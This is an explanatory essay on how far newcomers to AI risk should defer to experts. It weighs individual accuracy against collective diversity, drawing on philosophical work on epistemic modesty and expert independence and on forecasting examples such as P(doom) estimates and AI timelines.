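# Individual accuracy and collective diversity when newcomers to AI risk defer to experts

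## What is at issue when a newcomer to AI risk defers

AI risk is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophes, including human extinction, and how people could prevent them. The field is young, its central questions concern events that have not happened, and its best-known researchers disagree with one another. A newcomer, meaning someone in roughly their first two years of studying or working on AI risk, has to decide how far to trust those researchers. Deference means holding or acting on a view mainly because someone else holds it, not because one has assessed the reasons for it. Most people defer to doctors and engineers every day without harm, but in AI risk deference has a downside that falls partly on other people. If most newcomers adopt the same experts' views, fewer people are left to notice where the experts are wrong.

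In March 2026, a university freshman was trying to plan a career around AI. Other people had better information and had spent thousands more hours forecasting when powerful AI would arrive, so the student half-jokingly considered assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster, rolling it, and planning around whichever date came up.

There are reasonable arguments for the die. Nobody has time to work out every important question from the ground up, and on most questions one can find somebody with better judgement than one's own. Experts know things that an outsider cannot work out by thinking alone. Averages of many forecasts have beaten clever individuals who expected to do better, and people who know little about a subject are also poor judges of their own reasoning about it. The student weighed these arguments against the experts' disagreement, the youth of the field, and the occasions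 in history when an expert consensus was badly wrong. The die also obscures the choice of whose names go on its faces, which matters because a machine learning professor who has thought about the question for twenty minutes will give a different number from a full-time forecaster. The student eventually rejected the choice as posed. *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a companion post on careers, calls it a false binary and says that a newcomer probably cannot out-predict the leading forecasters, but should still understand why they believe what they do.

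### The questions on which newcomers defer

One question is how likely a catastrophe is. The usual shorthand for this probability is P(doom), a term that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes as suddenly mainstream. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. A newcomer can repeat that figure without knowing what evidence should lower it to 3% or raise it to 40%.

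Newcomers also defer on AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. They have many forecasts to choose from. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put a little under 30% on AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028. He called his guesses unstable, and his previous estimate was about 15%, so a newcomer who had adopted it and not updated would have been at about half his new estimate.

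Forecasts also become distorted when people borrow them. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that nobody should feel sure. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, spreads his probability widely: 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Many people know Kokotajlo through *AI 2027*, a scenario whose writing he led. One of his co-authors explained under Ord's essay that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, that he later moved it to 2028, and that the group kept the old date because changing a near-final draft would have taken a lot of work. A reader who infers Kokotajlo's median from the title therefore gets it wrong. According to *Dangers of deference*, people who defer generally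 risk adopting beliefs that would explain an expert's visible behaviour but that the expert never held.

Newcomers must also choose what to work on. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* the student compares rushing into technical research with staying at university to build foundations. With invented numbers, rushing yields 5 units of impact if powerful AI comes soon and 2 if it comes later, while staying yields 0 and 50. At even odds the expected values are 3.5 and 25. Rushing is better only if the chance *p* of early arrival satisfies 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 50(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to exceed about 91%. Almost no forecaster is that confident, so on these numbers it hardly matters which one the student believes. The choice depends instead on the guess that patient work could do ten times as much good as rushing ever could, and the student had no expert to copy for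 that guess. *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* goes further, arguing that people whose plans change with every new forecast should look for work that does not depend on the date.

Mistakes on all of these questions take a long time to discover. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. A timeline forecast takes years to prove wrong, and even then people may dispute whether it was wrong. Ord compares the approach to human-level AI with hikers climbing into a cloud, who agree from the valley where the cloud is but cannot say at which step they entered it. Research directions are hard to judge because nobody can properly test a method for controlling much stronger systems until such systems exist. Ordinary science does settle disputes, but it can take decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions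 in 1896, and Cotra (2026) estimates in *Science and speculation* that a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form.

Some feedback does arrive sooner, because forecasters make predictions about next year's AI systems that others can check. But success on these predictions may not carry over to longer-range questions. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats how far that success decays on other kinds of questions as an open problem. The same doubt applies to a human expert with a good short-range record.

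### Terms

An independent impression is what a person would conclude from the evidence and arguments, without giving any weight to the fact that others hold a given view. If a newcomer who has studied the trends would guess 2040 for human-level AI without having heard anyone else's date, her independent impression is 2040. Her all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others believe. If she learns that most specialists expect human-level AI sooner and moves her guess to 2035, that is her all-things-considered view.

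People in the field do distinguish the views they hold before deferring from those they hold after, though not perfectly. One commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter said these figures were closer to a view without deference, and that deferring would widen the distribution and push the median somewhat later. The commenter published the less deferential figures to avoid cascades of deference, but admitted that the distinction is hard to make when one's views come from talking to many people.

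Individual accuracy is how close one person's beliefs are to the truth, averaged over questions. A newcomer whose forecasts of AI test scores miss by 4 points on average is more accurate than a colleague whose forecasts miss by 9. Pooled judgement is the single answer from combining many people's views, for example by averaging or voting. A funder might average ten researchers' estimates of P(doom) before deciding what to support.

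Pooling judgments helps cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but not correlated errors, where people tend to be wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that the general public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Averaging the three groups' forecasts would therefore still have underestimated progress.

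Exploration means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them, and exploitation means using the option that currently looks best. A newcomer who spends a year on a neglected method for making AI systems follow human intentions is exploring, while one who joins the most promising established project is exploiting.

### The argument

The worry about deference runs as follows.

1. Experts on AI risk are on average more accurate than newcomers.
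2. So deferring to experts improves a newcomer's beliefs.
3. Deferring keeps the newcomer's private information (evidence or reasoning that one person has and that has not yet entered the group's shared view) out of the pool, and makes people's errors more alike.
4. So what is best for each newcomer may be worse for all.

Premise 1 is open to dispute because expertise is hard to recognise where feedback is poor. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Todd's scores partly support the premise, since AI experts were more accurate than the public. They also complicate it, because superforecasters, whom many people would choose to trust, did worst along with the public.

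Premise 2 doesn't follow from expert accuracy alone. The newcomer also has to pick the right experts and understand their views correctly, which the confusion over *AI 2027* shows is harder than it sounds. The case for mostly deferring rests on these two premises and on the claim that a newcomer's own corrections would usually make things worse.

Premise 3 raises the questions of how much newcomers know that the experts do not and how much people in the field already defer. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that many people in AI safety and the communities around it have converged on a set of claims, namely that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. Such agreement could come from many people weighing the same evidence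 or from an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and so stop revealing what they themselves know. An observer cannot tell which from the agreement alone. By contrast, Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, argues that online forums such as LessWrong reward people for unusual opinions about AI while those who merely agree stay quiet, so the range of opinion on display is far wider than the range among the ablest members. If he is right, the public pool lacks honest reports of agreement, and a newcomer who strains to be original adds noise.

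Premise 4 depends on how the gains and losses from deference balance. Critics can accept that deference makes people's errors more alike but deny that it makes the pooled judgement worse, because it also makes each person's judgement more accurate. They can also deny that a field needs people with different beliefs to try different approaches, because a funder or research director could assign the approaches. Even if it is harmful for everyone to defer, dividing the work between people who defer and people who do not might avoid the harm.

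### Rational individuals and irrational groups

Philosophers of science have long suspected that a group of better reasoners doesn't always reason better as a group. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved that they can be right. The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one.

In their model a number of scientists each choose, round after round, among several approaches to a problem. Each approach pays off with a fixed probability that nobody knows. After every round a scientist sees her own result and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. A method is a rule that turns the results seen so far into a chance of choosing each approach next, and the best approach is the one with the highest expected payoff. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues then define four standards of success:

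- A method is *convergent in isolation* if a scientist who uses it alone chooses a best approach with a probability that approaches one as the rounds go on.
- A collection of methods is *convergent in an isolated group* if every scientist in a connected network succeeds in that same sense, provided that they all use methods from the collection and that each method has at least one user.
- A method is *universally convergent* if its user succeeds whatever the other people in the network do.
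- A collection is *group universally convergent* if its users all succeed even inside a larger community of outsiders, provided that chains of fellow users connect them.

A way of choosing experiments that works for a scientist on her own can fail when everyone in a group uses it. Suppose a scientist usually follows the approach with the best results so far but sometimes picks one at random. She picks at random less often as evidence accumulates, which seems sensible. In round *n*, her chance of a random pick is 1/*n*^(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the number of experiments she has seen, including her own, and *y* is the number she has run. If she works alone, *x* equals *y*, so the chance is 1/*n*. The expected number of random picks then grows slowly without limit, to about 7 after a thousand rounds and 14 after a million, and she never abandons any approach for good. If she has two colleagues,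 she sees three experiments for each one she runs. The chance falls to 1/*n*³, and the expected number of random picks over all time is only about 1.2. If everyone behaves this way, a few unlucky early results can make the whole group abandon the best approach permanently. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues call this problem groupthink, although nobody in the group is lazy or conformist.

In the reverse case, each scientist has a favourite approach, which she tries in round *n* with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise she uses whichever approach has done best so far. A scientist working alone can get stuck, because if a poor favourite succeeds early, she never tries anything else. But if every approach is somebody's favourite, the best one keeps getting trials, its results pass from colleague to colleague, and the whole network adopts it in the long run. The scientists' stubbornness helps only because they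 increasingly follow the evidence instead of their favourites.

Under the stricter, universal standards, a group succeeds if every member's method succeeds whatever group it is used in. The converse does not hold, because a group can meet the universal standard even when none of its members' methods does, as the scientists with favourites again show.

These theorems support little more than the word "may" in premise 4. They show that such methods exist, not that they are common, and they assume an unlimited number of rounds, which people working on AI risk may not have. Members of the model also share only results, never opinions, so none of them defers in the sense relevant to newcomers. Estimating how much harm deference does in an actual field requires evidence and models in which people copy one another's conclusions.

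### Three positions

Some people think newcomers should mostly defer, because their own judgement will usually add more error than information. Others think newcomers should judge for themselves, accepting some loss of individual accuracy to give the field an independent check. A third group wants newcomers to keep their own view and tell others what it is, but act on the shared one.

This last advice targets premise 3, since deferring keeps information out of the pool only if the person who defers also keeps quiet about her own impression. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends the related habit of saying openly that a judgement rests mainly on deference, then speculating freely about the reasons for it. A newcomer who does this does not have to abandon the judgement each time she can't find an argument for it, and her listeners know not to count it as a separate opinion.

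## The case that newcomers should mostly defer

Adam and Beatrice are looking at a tree. Adam is 80% confident it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. They are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed, but they still disagree. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either of them, so he should settle on 60%. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam may feel that Beatrice gives the leaf shape too little weight, but she feels that he gives it too much, and either of them could be wrong.

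Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, concludes from cases like this that on nearly every question, a person's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally capable person, and better judges should count for more. This advice applies to the all-things-considered view. Adam's 80% already reflects what he knows about leaves, so that knowledge still counts when he moves to 60%. If he moved back towards 80% because of it, he would be counting it twice.

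An expert's judgement is more reliable than a newcomer's, so when they disagree, the newcomer should move much more than halfway towards the expert's view. Lewis compares an amateur's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and the sundial adds practically nothing for someone who can read the clock.

People who reject an expert view often point to some flaw in the experts. Lewis asks how they are better. A newcomer who points out that AI forecasters have a poor record has no record of her own, and one who suspects that AI risk attracts people with a taste for catastrophe was attracted to it too. Even if she has good reason to discount one group, another may still be better placed than she is. If she thinks she has spotted something the experts missed, Lewis advises her to predict how much they would change their minds on hearing it, then tell them and find out.

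Lewis did not want newcomers to copy the field's most famous people. He complained of "agreement approaching fawning obeisance to a small set of people" in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and in the rationalist community, which grew around online writing about clear thinking. Much of the early work on AI risk came from these two overlapping groups. Lewis thought their members overrated their own leaders relative to specialists elsewhere, so a newcomer who follows his advice has to consult a wider set of experts than she is likely to meet at first.

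### How much weight a newcomer's own estimate deserves

A little arithmetic tests how far the sundial comparison holds. Suppose an expert and a newcomer both estimate the year in which AI will reach some level of capability. Neither leans systematically early or late, but both miss. Let the expert's error variance (the average squared miss) be 1 and the newcomer's be 9, so that her typical miss is three times as large. If their errors are independent and she puts weight *w* on her own estimate and 1 − *w* on the expert's, the error variance of the combination is

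9*w*² + (1 − *w*)².

The variance is smallest when *w* is 0.1, where it is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9. A newcomer who wants the truth should therefore give her own estimate a weight of 10%, which makes her slightly more accurate than the expert. At a weight of 20% the variance is back to 1, the same as if she had copied the expert, and at 50% it is 2.5. With two equally good judges, the same method gives each half the weight, which is what Lewis recommends to Adam and Beatrice.

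The newcomer's errors are rarely independent of the expert's. Write *c* for the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation multiplied by the two typical misses. Her best weight is then

*w* = (1 − *c*) / (1 + 9 − 2*c*).

If the correlation is 1/3, *c* is 1/3 × 1 × 3 = 1, and her best weight is zero. The variance of any combination is 1 + 8*w*², so any weight she gives her own estimate makes the answer worse.

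A correlation of 1/3 is what one would expect if the newcomer learned the subject from the expert's writings. Suppose the expert's error variance is 1, and she takes over the expert's estimate, mistakes included, and adds misunderstandings of her own with a variance of 8. Her total error variance is then 9, and her error has a correlation of 1/3 with the expert's. Her estimate contains no useful information that the expert's lacks, so the best weight to give it is zero. Reading more carefully would make her more accurate, but the best weight stays at zero as long as she is only getting closer to what the expert thinks. Her estimate deserves some weight only if she corrects one of the expert's mistakes or brings evidence that the expert lacks.

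Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* recounts a similar argument from Alvin Goldman, that a source adds no evidence if it repeats another indiscriminately. Jennifer Lackey replied that experts normally do some checking before they repeat each other. A newcomer can check things too. If her study removes half of the expert's error from her own estimate, and her total variance is still 9, the best weight on her estimate rises to about 6%. The combined variance is then 0.97, only slightly below the expert's own variance of 1.

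These variances are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for questions about AI. Averaging is also the wrong method when two people have seen different evidence. In an example from an online discussion of deference, a woman starts from odds of 1 to 6 on some claim, and her evidence moves her to 2 to 1. An equally rational friend starts from the same odds, sees entirely separate evidence and arrives at 1 to 2. Averaging would make the woman less confident. But the friend's evidence tripled the odds, so she should triple hers, giving 6 to 1. Lewis concedes in a footnote that averaging fails in some such cases and regards it as an approximation. A newcomer with private information can improve on averaging, but only if she knows what the expert's figure already takes into account.

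### Whether to give it any weight at all

Some philosophers think that a non-expert should not even try to keep the 10%. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgement, and assessing the arguments for oneself. He argues that nobody would choose a measuring device that is right 60% of the time over one that is right 80% of the time, and that the same applies when the less reliable device is one's own mind. When experts agree, someone who thinks the matter through will either reach the same conclusion and gain nothing, reach a different one and probably be wrong, or stay undecided and miss a belief that was probably true.

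Huemer rejects the compromise of giving one's own impression a small weight. He argues that people are tempted to overrate their own impressions, so someone who tries to give hers a little weight will probably give it too much. The figures above support this argument. With independent errors, the best possible weighting lowers the variance by 0.1, while treating oneself as the expert's equal raises it by 1.5.

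He also poses a puzzle for people who teach students to think for themselves. A sincere undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course tells his professor that he has studied whether moral claims can be true or false and has concluded that they cannot. Hardly any professor would adopt the view on that basis. But if the student's careful thinking is too unreliable to persuade a professor who knows exactly how he reached his conclusion, it is hard to see why it should persuade the student.

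In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) defends a view she calls pre-emption. If I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out myself, then the authority's belief should replace my own reasons, not just be added to them. She makes clear in her book *Epistemic Authority* that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe that instead. She takes her main argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that always following a better judge gives a person the judge's error rate, and that sometimes overruling the judge raises it.

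Arnon Keren objects that a person who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski answers that the authority can recommend suspending judgement too, so the follower still does best by following. We can check this with Huemer's two devices. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a newcomer is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is right about 73% of the time, so the newcomer should never switch to her own answer. When they agree, the expert is right about 86% of the time. The newcomer can therefore use her own view to decide how confident to be, even though it never changes which answer is more likely. If she refuses to believe anything less than 75% likely, she should suspend judgement whenever they disagree, as Keren says. This matters in AI risk, where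 much of the argument is about probabilities.

Pre-emption also goes wrong when the newcomer knows something that the authority doesn't. Jäger's (2022) handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński about carefully planning a long flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named a different route and altitude, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered his pupil's calculations. Jäger describes a moderate position on which pre-emption is right when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. This position may fit someone in her first month of reading about AI risk, but it fits less well once she has worked on one narrow problem for two years.

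### Do people defer too little?

A commenter named Stefan argued that people in effective altruism defer too little, on a page of comments where most participants worried that they defer too much. He wrote that people evaluating an action should generally give their own beliefs about its effects no special weight, and that almost everybody gives them far too much. Effective altruists have moved away from this habit, but he doubted that they had moved far enough. He thought the staff of the largest organisations were closer to the right level. He often saw people on the forum criticise long-standing practices without first asking whether others had thought about them for longer.

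Asked for examples, he said that he could not demonstrate a case of too little deference, because whether a critic should have deferred depends on whether the critic was right. This weakens his argument, which rests on a general human tendency and his own sense of the forum. But examples on the other side are no easier to judge. One respondent cited two projects as enormously valuable even though experienced people had advised against them, and one of the two was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in one of the largest frauds in American history.

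### A newcomer's account

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, says the advice to think for himself made him so anxious that he nearly gave up on AI safety. When he was entering the field, he kept hearing that he should form his own view of it and not work on something merely because cleverer people cared about it. He took this to mean that before he graduated he had to settle whether the problem was real and which research was best, even though the researchers disagreed so much that most of them had to be wrong. Instead, he took a year out, did three internships in different kinds of safety research, and accepted a job at Anthropic without being sure it was his best option. His views formed gradually while he worked. After more than a year of full-time research, he was still deferring on many points, and he thought this was fine.

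Nanda gives four reasons for forming one's own view. First, it might be more accurate, though he is mostly unconvinced, because it is not hard to find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer, and one can average several of their views. Second, it might help the community by exposing ideas that others have missed and by preventing information cascades. Third, it helps with motivation, because it is hard to work on something one doesn't believe in. Fourth, it improves research, because researchers make many small decisions every day that depend on their sense of what is going on. For himself, he ranks motivation first, research quality next and the benefit to the community far behind. He considers the community reason legitimate but would not spend more than about 5% of his effort on it.

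A commenter thought this too low, saying that the arguments for the long-term importance of AI safety had been underdeveloped about two years earlier and were in much better shape now that many more people had published their own views. Nanda replied that the total benefit may have been large but looked much smaller when divided among everyone who had tried. He added that even this average overstated what would be lost if the pressure eased, because the people who would stop are those least keen to form views and are probably the least likely to contribute something important. He wasn't confident of this, and by the end of the exchange the commenter wasn't confident either.

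Dividing the benefit among all the newcomers doesn't settle whether their effort is worthwhile, because each share can still exceed the time each person spends. Suppose a thousand newcomers each spend 100 hours forming a view, and one of them finds a mistake whose correction saves the field a million hours of misdirected work. The average return is 1,000 hours for every 100 spent. If the correction saves only 50,000 hours, the average return is 50 hours and the effort was a waste. Nanda's argument needs an estimate of the total benefit, which neither he nor the commenter had. His second point is stronger, provided that the people who give up are the ones with least to offer. His own story gives reason to doubt that, because he nearly left out of anxiety, which is a poor guide to who will become a good researcher.

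### Choosing whom to trust

In the discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis wrote that his opponents have to show both that experts fail fairly often in ways a sensible outsider could improve on, and that the outsider can reliably tell when this has happened. But people who defer also have to be able to tell who the experts are. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had pressed Lewis with hard cases, argued in the same discussion that you need to know a good deal about a subject to judge who is your equal or superior in it.

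Worsnip presents identifying experts as a dilemma. People with the public standing of experts are easy to find but may not deserve trust. People who are reliably right do deserve it, but checking their record requires an independent way of knowing the answers, and anyone who has that hardly needs experts. Choosing which field's experts to trust raises the same problem. Lewis imagines somebody in the early 1940s asking whether much more powerful explosives were on the way. Explosives specialists would have said no, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said yes. The student who thought of rolling a die would similarly have had to choose between machine learning professors and full-time forecasters.

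Deciding how much to defer to an expert can take a lot of work, as Ben Garfinkel's doubts about Eliezer Yudkowsky show. It is natural to defer to Yudkowsky because he developed many of the original arguments about AI risk and has probably thought about it for longer than anyone else. But after reading old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists, Garfinkel came to believe that Yudkowsky had made some dramatic and overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career. In his late teens or early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would probably kill everybody within about a decade. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk should get no more weight than those of other established researchers. He pointed out that people can be early to an idea because they are overconfident, so being first doesn't make somebody a reliable judge of it.

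Garfinkel later conceded that he had cherry-picked his examples, as he had said in the post, and had not really defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserved. One critic objected that people who break new ground always have mixed records, while cautious people who make no large claims have no mistakes to find. The critic thought people should defer to a thinker like Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously and worry less about his exact probabilities. Another participant answered that grantmakers need the probabilities. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to stop a pandemic from doing so matters in only one possible future in 10,000, compared with one in two if the chance is 50%. The 99.99% figure was second-hand, and the critic guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, but at 95% the work would still matter in only one future in twenty.

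This suggests that a newcomer should spread her trust across several experts, not that she should favour her own estimate over Yudkowsky's. If she averages several experts' estimates, the result can be accurate even if she chose some of the experts badly. Suppose she cannot tell which of two people is the real expert, and their error variances are 1 and 15. If she picks one at random, her expected squared error is 8, a little better than the 9 she would get alone. If she averages the two and their errors are independent, it falls to 4.

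### When the experts disagree

Experts on AI risk disagree about almost everything a newcomer wants to know. Huemer thinks a newcomer should suspend judgement in such cases. If people with more time and knowledge have failed to settle a question, the available evidence probably doesn't settle it, and she is unlikely to do better. Lewis likewise advises having little confidence in any answer. On AI timelines, this leads to something like the wide spread of dates that Ord recommends.

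A participant in the discussion with Stefan took the disagreement as a reason to defer less. This person argued that many questions in effective altruism are philosophical or concern the distant future, and that most experts have little advantage on them over a clever, quantitative student. That would undermine the claim that experts are more accurate and change how much weight a newcomer should give her own view, but it would not justify relying on that view alone. If ten experts are no better than she is, and everyone's errors are independent, she is one of eleven equally good judges, and her estimate deserves a weight of one eleventh.

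Suspending judgement is harder when a newcomer has to act. She can consider a range of dates, but she can't work on ten research projects at once, and Nanda himself thinks that a researcher will get more done by fully adopting one person's outlook. Even if she defers to experts about the probabilities, she still needs a way to choose a project. Nanda suggests choosing the one that suits her best and trusting the person who leads it. Many research assistants and engineers can do this without having a view of the whole field.

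### What a copied belief cannot do

A person who copies an expert's conclusion doesn't know what should change it, so she can update only after the expert does. If the expert stops publishing, she won't know when the conclusion is out of date. Lewis admits that modesty causes this delay, but replies that it also protects people from being persuaded by bad arguments, and that bad new arguments are more common than good ones.

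Copying does more harm in research. Jäger argues that understanding involves seeing how the reasons for and against a claim fit together, and that good teachers therefore want their pupils to work through their own reasons, not discard them. Huemer considers the related objection that students need critical thinking so that some can become philosophers. He answers that very few will, and that a later gain in knowledge would not make a student's belief rational now. His first answer doesn't apply to AI risk, where many newcomers intend to become researchers. His second does, but it concerns only what a newcomer should believe today, and she also has to decide how to spend the next two years.

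Nanda advises treating deference as a starting point. He asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces the risk, then repeats the answer in his own words and lets them correct him, until he can predict what they would say about a new question. He then compares several people's views, drops the parts he disagrees with and adds his own. He still defers a good deal on large decisions, and he tells other people which of his beliefs are borrowed. At Anthropic, he also made it a priority to absorb as much as he could of his mentor Chris Olah's outlook. A newcomer who does this well will become a better researcher, but her estimates will add nothing to her mentor's until she starts to correct the mentor's mistakes.

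## The case that independent judgement is owed to others

For almost any question about the public world, you can find someone at least as likely as you are to answer it correctly. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén (2021) asks why anyone should still judge such questions for themselves. He supposes that a person can learn someone else's opinion without effort and already considers it at least as reliable as her own. Deferring would then save her time without making her less accurate.

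Huemer and Zagzebski would tell a newcomer to defer to experts. Dellsén objects that their views don't explain why people evolved to think things through, or why people admire others who do. This objection is weak on its own, since people also evolved many habits that mislead them, but Dellsén also offers a positive reason for judging independently.

Dellsén sorts the possible reasons for judging independently by who benefits. A person has a directly egoistic reason if judging for herself is part of knowing or understanding the matter better. She has an indirectly egoistic reason if it makes her better informed later, and an altruistic reason if it makes other people better informed. Dellsén rejects the best-known egoistic reasons and defends an altruistic one.

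A newcomer might say that she judges for herself as practice. Dellsén replies that this only postpones the puzzle, because she could go on deferring even after she had the skill. But if other people will one day rely on her judgement, his altruistic reason for judging independently is also a reason to practise now.

### Understanding and disagreement

Suppose a student wants to understand why COVID-19 spread so fast in the spring of 2020. Other people can tell her how many people each infected person infected on average, and can give her the standard model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. She still won't understand the spread until she sees how these fit together, and nobody can see that for her. One might conclude that understanding requires independent judgement.

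Dellsén thinks this conflates two kinds of thinking. The student can follow her teacher's derivation and come to see why each quantity depends on the others without asking whether the teacher is right. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, regards understanding as the main thing a novice gains from thinking, but his example fits Dellsén's point. In it, a logic student believes a rule because her professor vouches for it, and later sees why it holds while still trusting the professor. Neel Nanda's habit of repeating researchers' reasons until he could predict their answers likewise produces understanding, but it doesn't test whether the researchers are right.

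The indirectly egoistic reason, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people who think for themselves disagree more, disagreement makes everyone gather more evidence, and so each person ends up closer to the truth. Dellsén disputes both steps.

More independent thinking doesn't necessarily produce more disagreement. If two people in a group of a thousand judge a yes-or-no question for themselves and reach opposite answers, and half of the others follow each of them, the group splits 500 to 500, the most disagreement possible. If a minority camp consists mostly of followers who then start to judge for themselves, many will probably join the majority, and disagreement will fall. So a loud dispute between two camps in AI risk doesn't show that many people have assessed the question themselves.

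Disagreement does not always help, either. In the late nineteenth century, German vision researchers split into two schools. Hermann von Helmholtz held that people learn to perceive space, and Ewald Hering held that the ability is inborn. They also disagreed about whether the eye has three or four kinds of colour receptor. Each side spent years trying to convert the other, with little success. Outsiders proposed compromises, which neither school took seriously. The dispute faded only around the 1920s, as Hering's most committed followers reached the end of their careers.

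Dellsén admits that nobody knows what German vision science would have achieved without the quarrel. He accepts that disagreement has often helped and does not deny that it correlates with successful inquiry. He argues only that the link is not general enough to explain why independent judgement is valuable. That standard is demanding, and a newcomer deciding whether to voice a doubt might be satisfied to know that disagreement helps more often than it hurts.

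### A consensus copied from a few scientists

About 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is partly responsible for global warming. Someone who has never looked at the evidence can still learn a lot from this agreement, because she can tell roughly who the experts are. If they were evenly split, she would learn little, because she can't tell which of them is best.

How strongly scientists' agreement supports a theory depends on how they came to agree. Dellsén imagines that a few powerful climate scientists proposed the theory and all the others accepted it on their word. The thousands of endorsements from the others would then give an outsider no additional reason to believe it, because they would have endorsed it even if the original few had made a mistake. He thinks real climate scientists come much closer to judging for themselves, often from different kinds of evidence,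 and that this is a large part of why their consensus deserves trust.

Suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and an expert accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. If one expert accepts it, an outsider should be 80% confident that it is true. If a second expert with the same record judges it separately and also accepts it, the outsider should be 94% confident. If the second expert copied the first, the outsider should stay at 80%. The second expert is right 80% of the time either way, so he gains no accuracy by judging the hypothesis himself. The outsider does benefit, which is why Dellsén calls this reason for independent judgement altruistic.

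Experts who judge separately can still read each other's papers and be persuaded by the arguments. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020) rules out only direct influence, where an expert accepts a claim because a colleague accepts it. This answers part of the complaint in Levy's *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (2023) that the usual ideal of autonomy is too individualistic and that good thinkers think with others.

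Dellsén's ideal also concerns what experts say in their role, where they can report an independent impression rather than their all-things-considered view. A doctor giving a second opinion, for example, may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what she concludes from the symptoms and tests. Experts can therefore accept Zagzebski's argument about belief and still give outsiders an independent judgement.

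Experts who judge independently will probably agree on fewer things and take longer to agree. Dellsén doesn't say how to weigh this drawback against the gain in reliability. If governments or companies must decide how to handle powerful AI within a few years, a trustworthy consensus could come too late.

### Can anyone prove that independence helps?

Dellsén tries to prove that agreement among experts is better evidence when they are more independent of one another. He measures a group's dependence as the probability that all its members accept a hypothesis, divided by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then compares a more dependent group with a less dependent one, assuming that each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept the hypothesis, and that the two groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true.

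The more dependent group agrees more often overall but, by assumption, no more often on truths. Its extra agreements must all be on falsehoods, so its agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but objects to the assumption that the groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. This assumption determines which group's agreement is stronger evidence, even though it seems to just keep the groups equally skilled. If the groups were instead equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is false, the more dependent group's agreement would be stronger evidence. The table below shows four invented pairs of experts. Every expert accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, and half of all hypotheses are true.

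| How the pair judges | Both accept a true hypothesis | Both accept a false hypothesis | Chance that a hypothesis they both accept is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| With extra agreement on falsehoods | 64% | 10% | 86% |
| With extra agreement on truths | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| One copies the other | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Extra agreement on truths can arise when experts exchange arguments. In Wright's example, Iris and Jill can each rule out some alternatives to a hypothesis but not enough to accept it. When they explain their reasoning to each other, they can rule out the rest, and both accept the hypothesis for good reasons. Their judgements are now more dependent, and the pair is more reliable. Wright concludes that no purely formal proof can succeed, because dependence alone doesn't determine whether the additional agreements are on truths or falsehoods. Determining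 that requires a claim about how groups actually reason.

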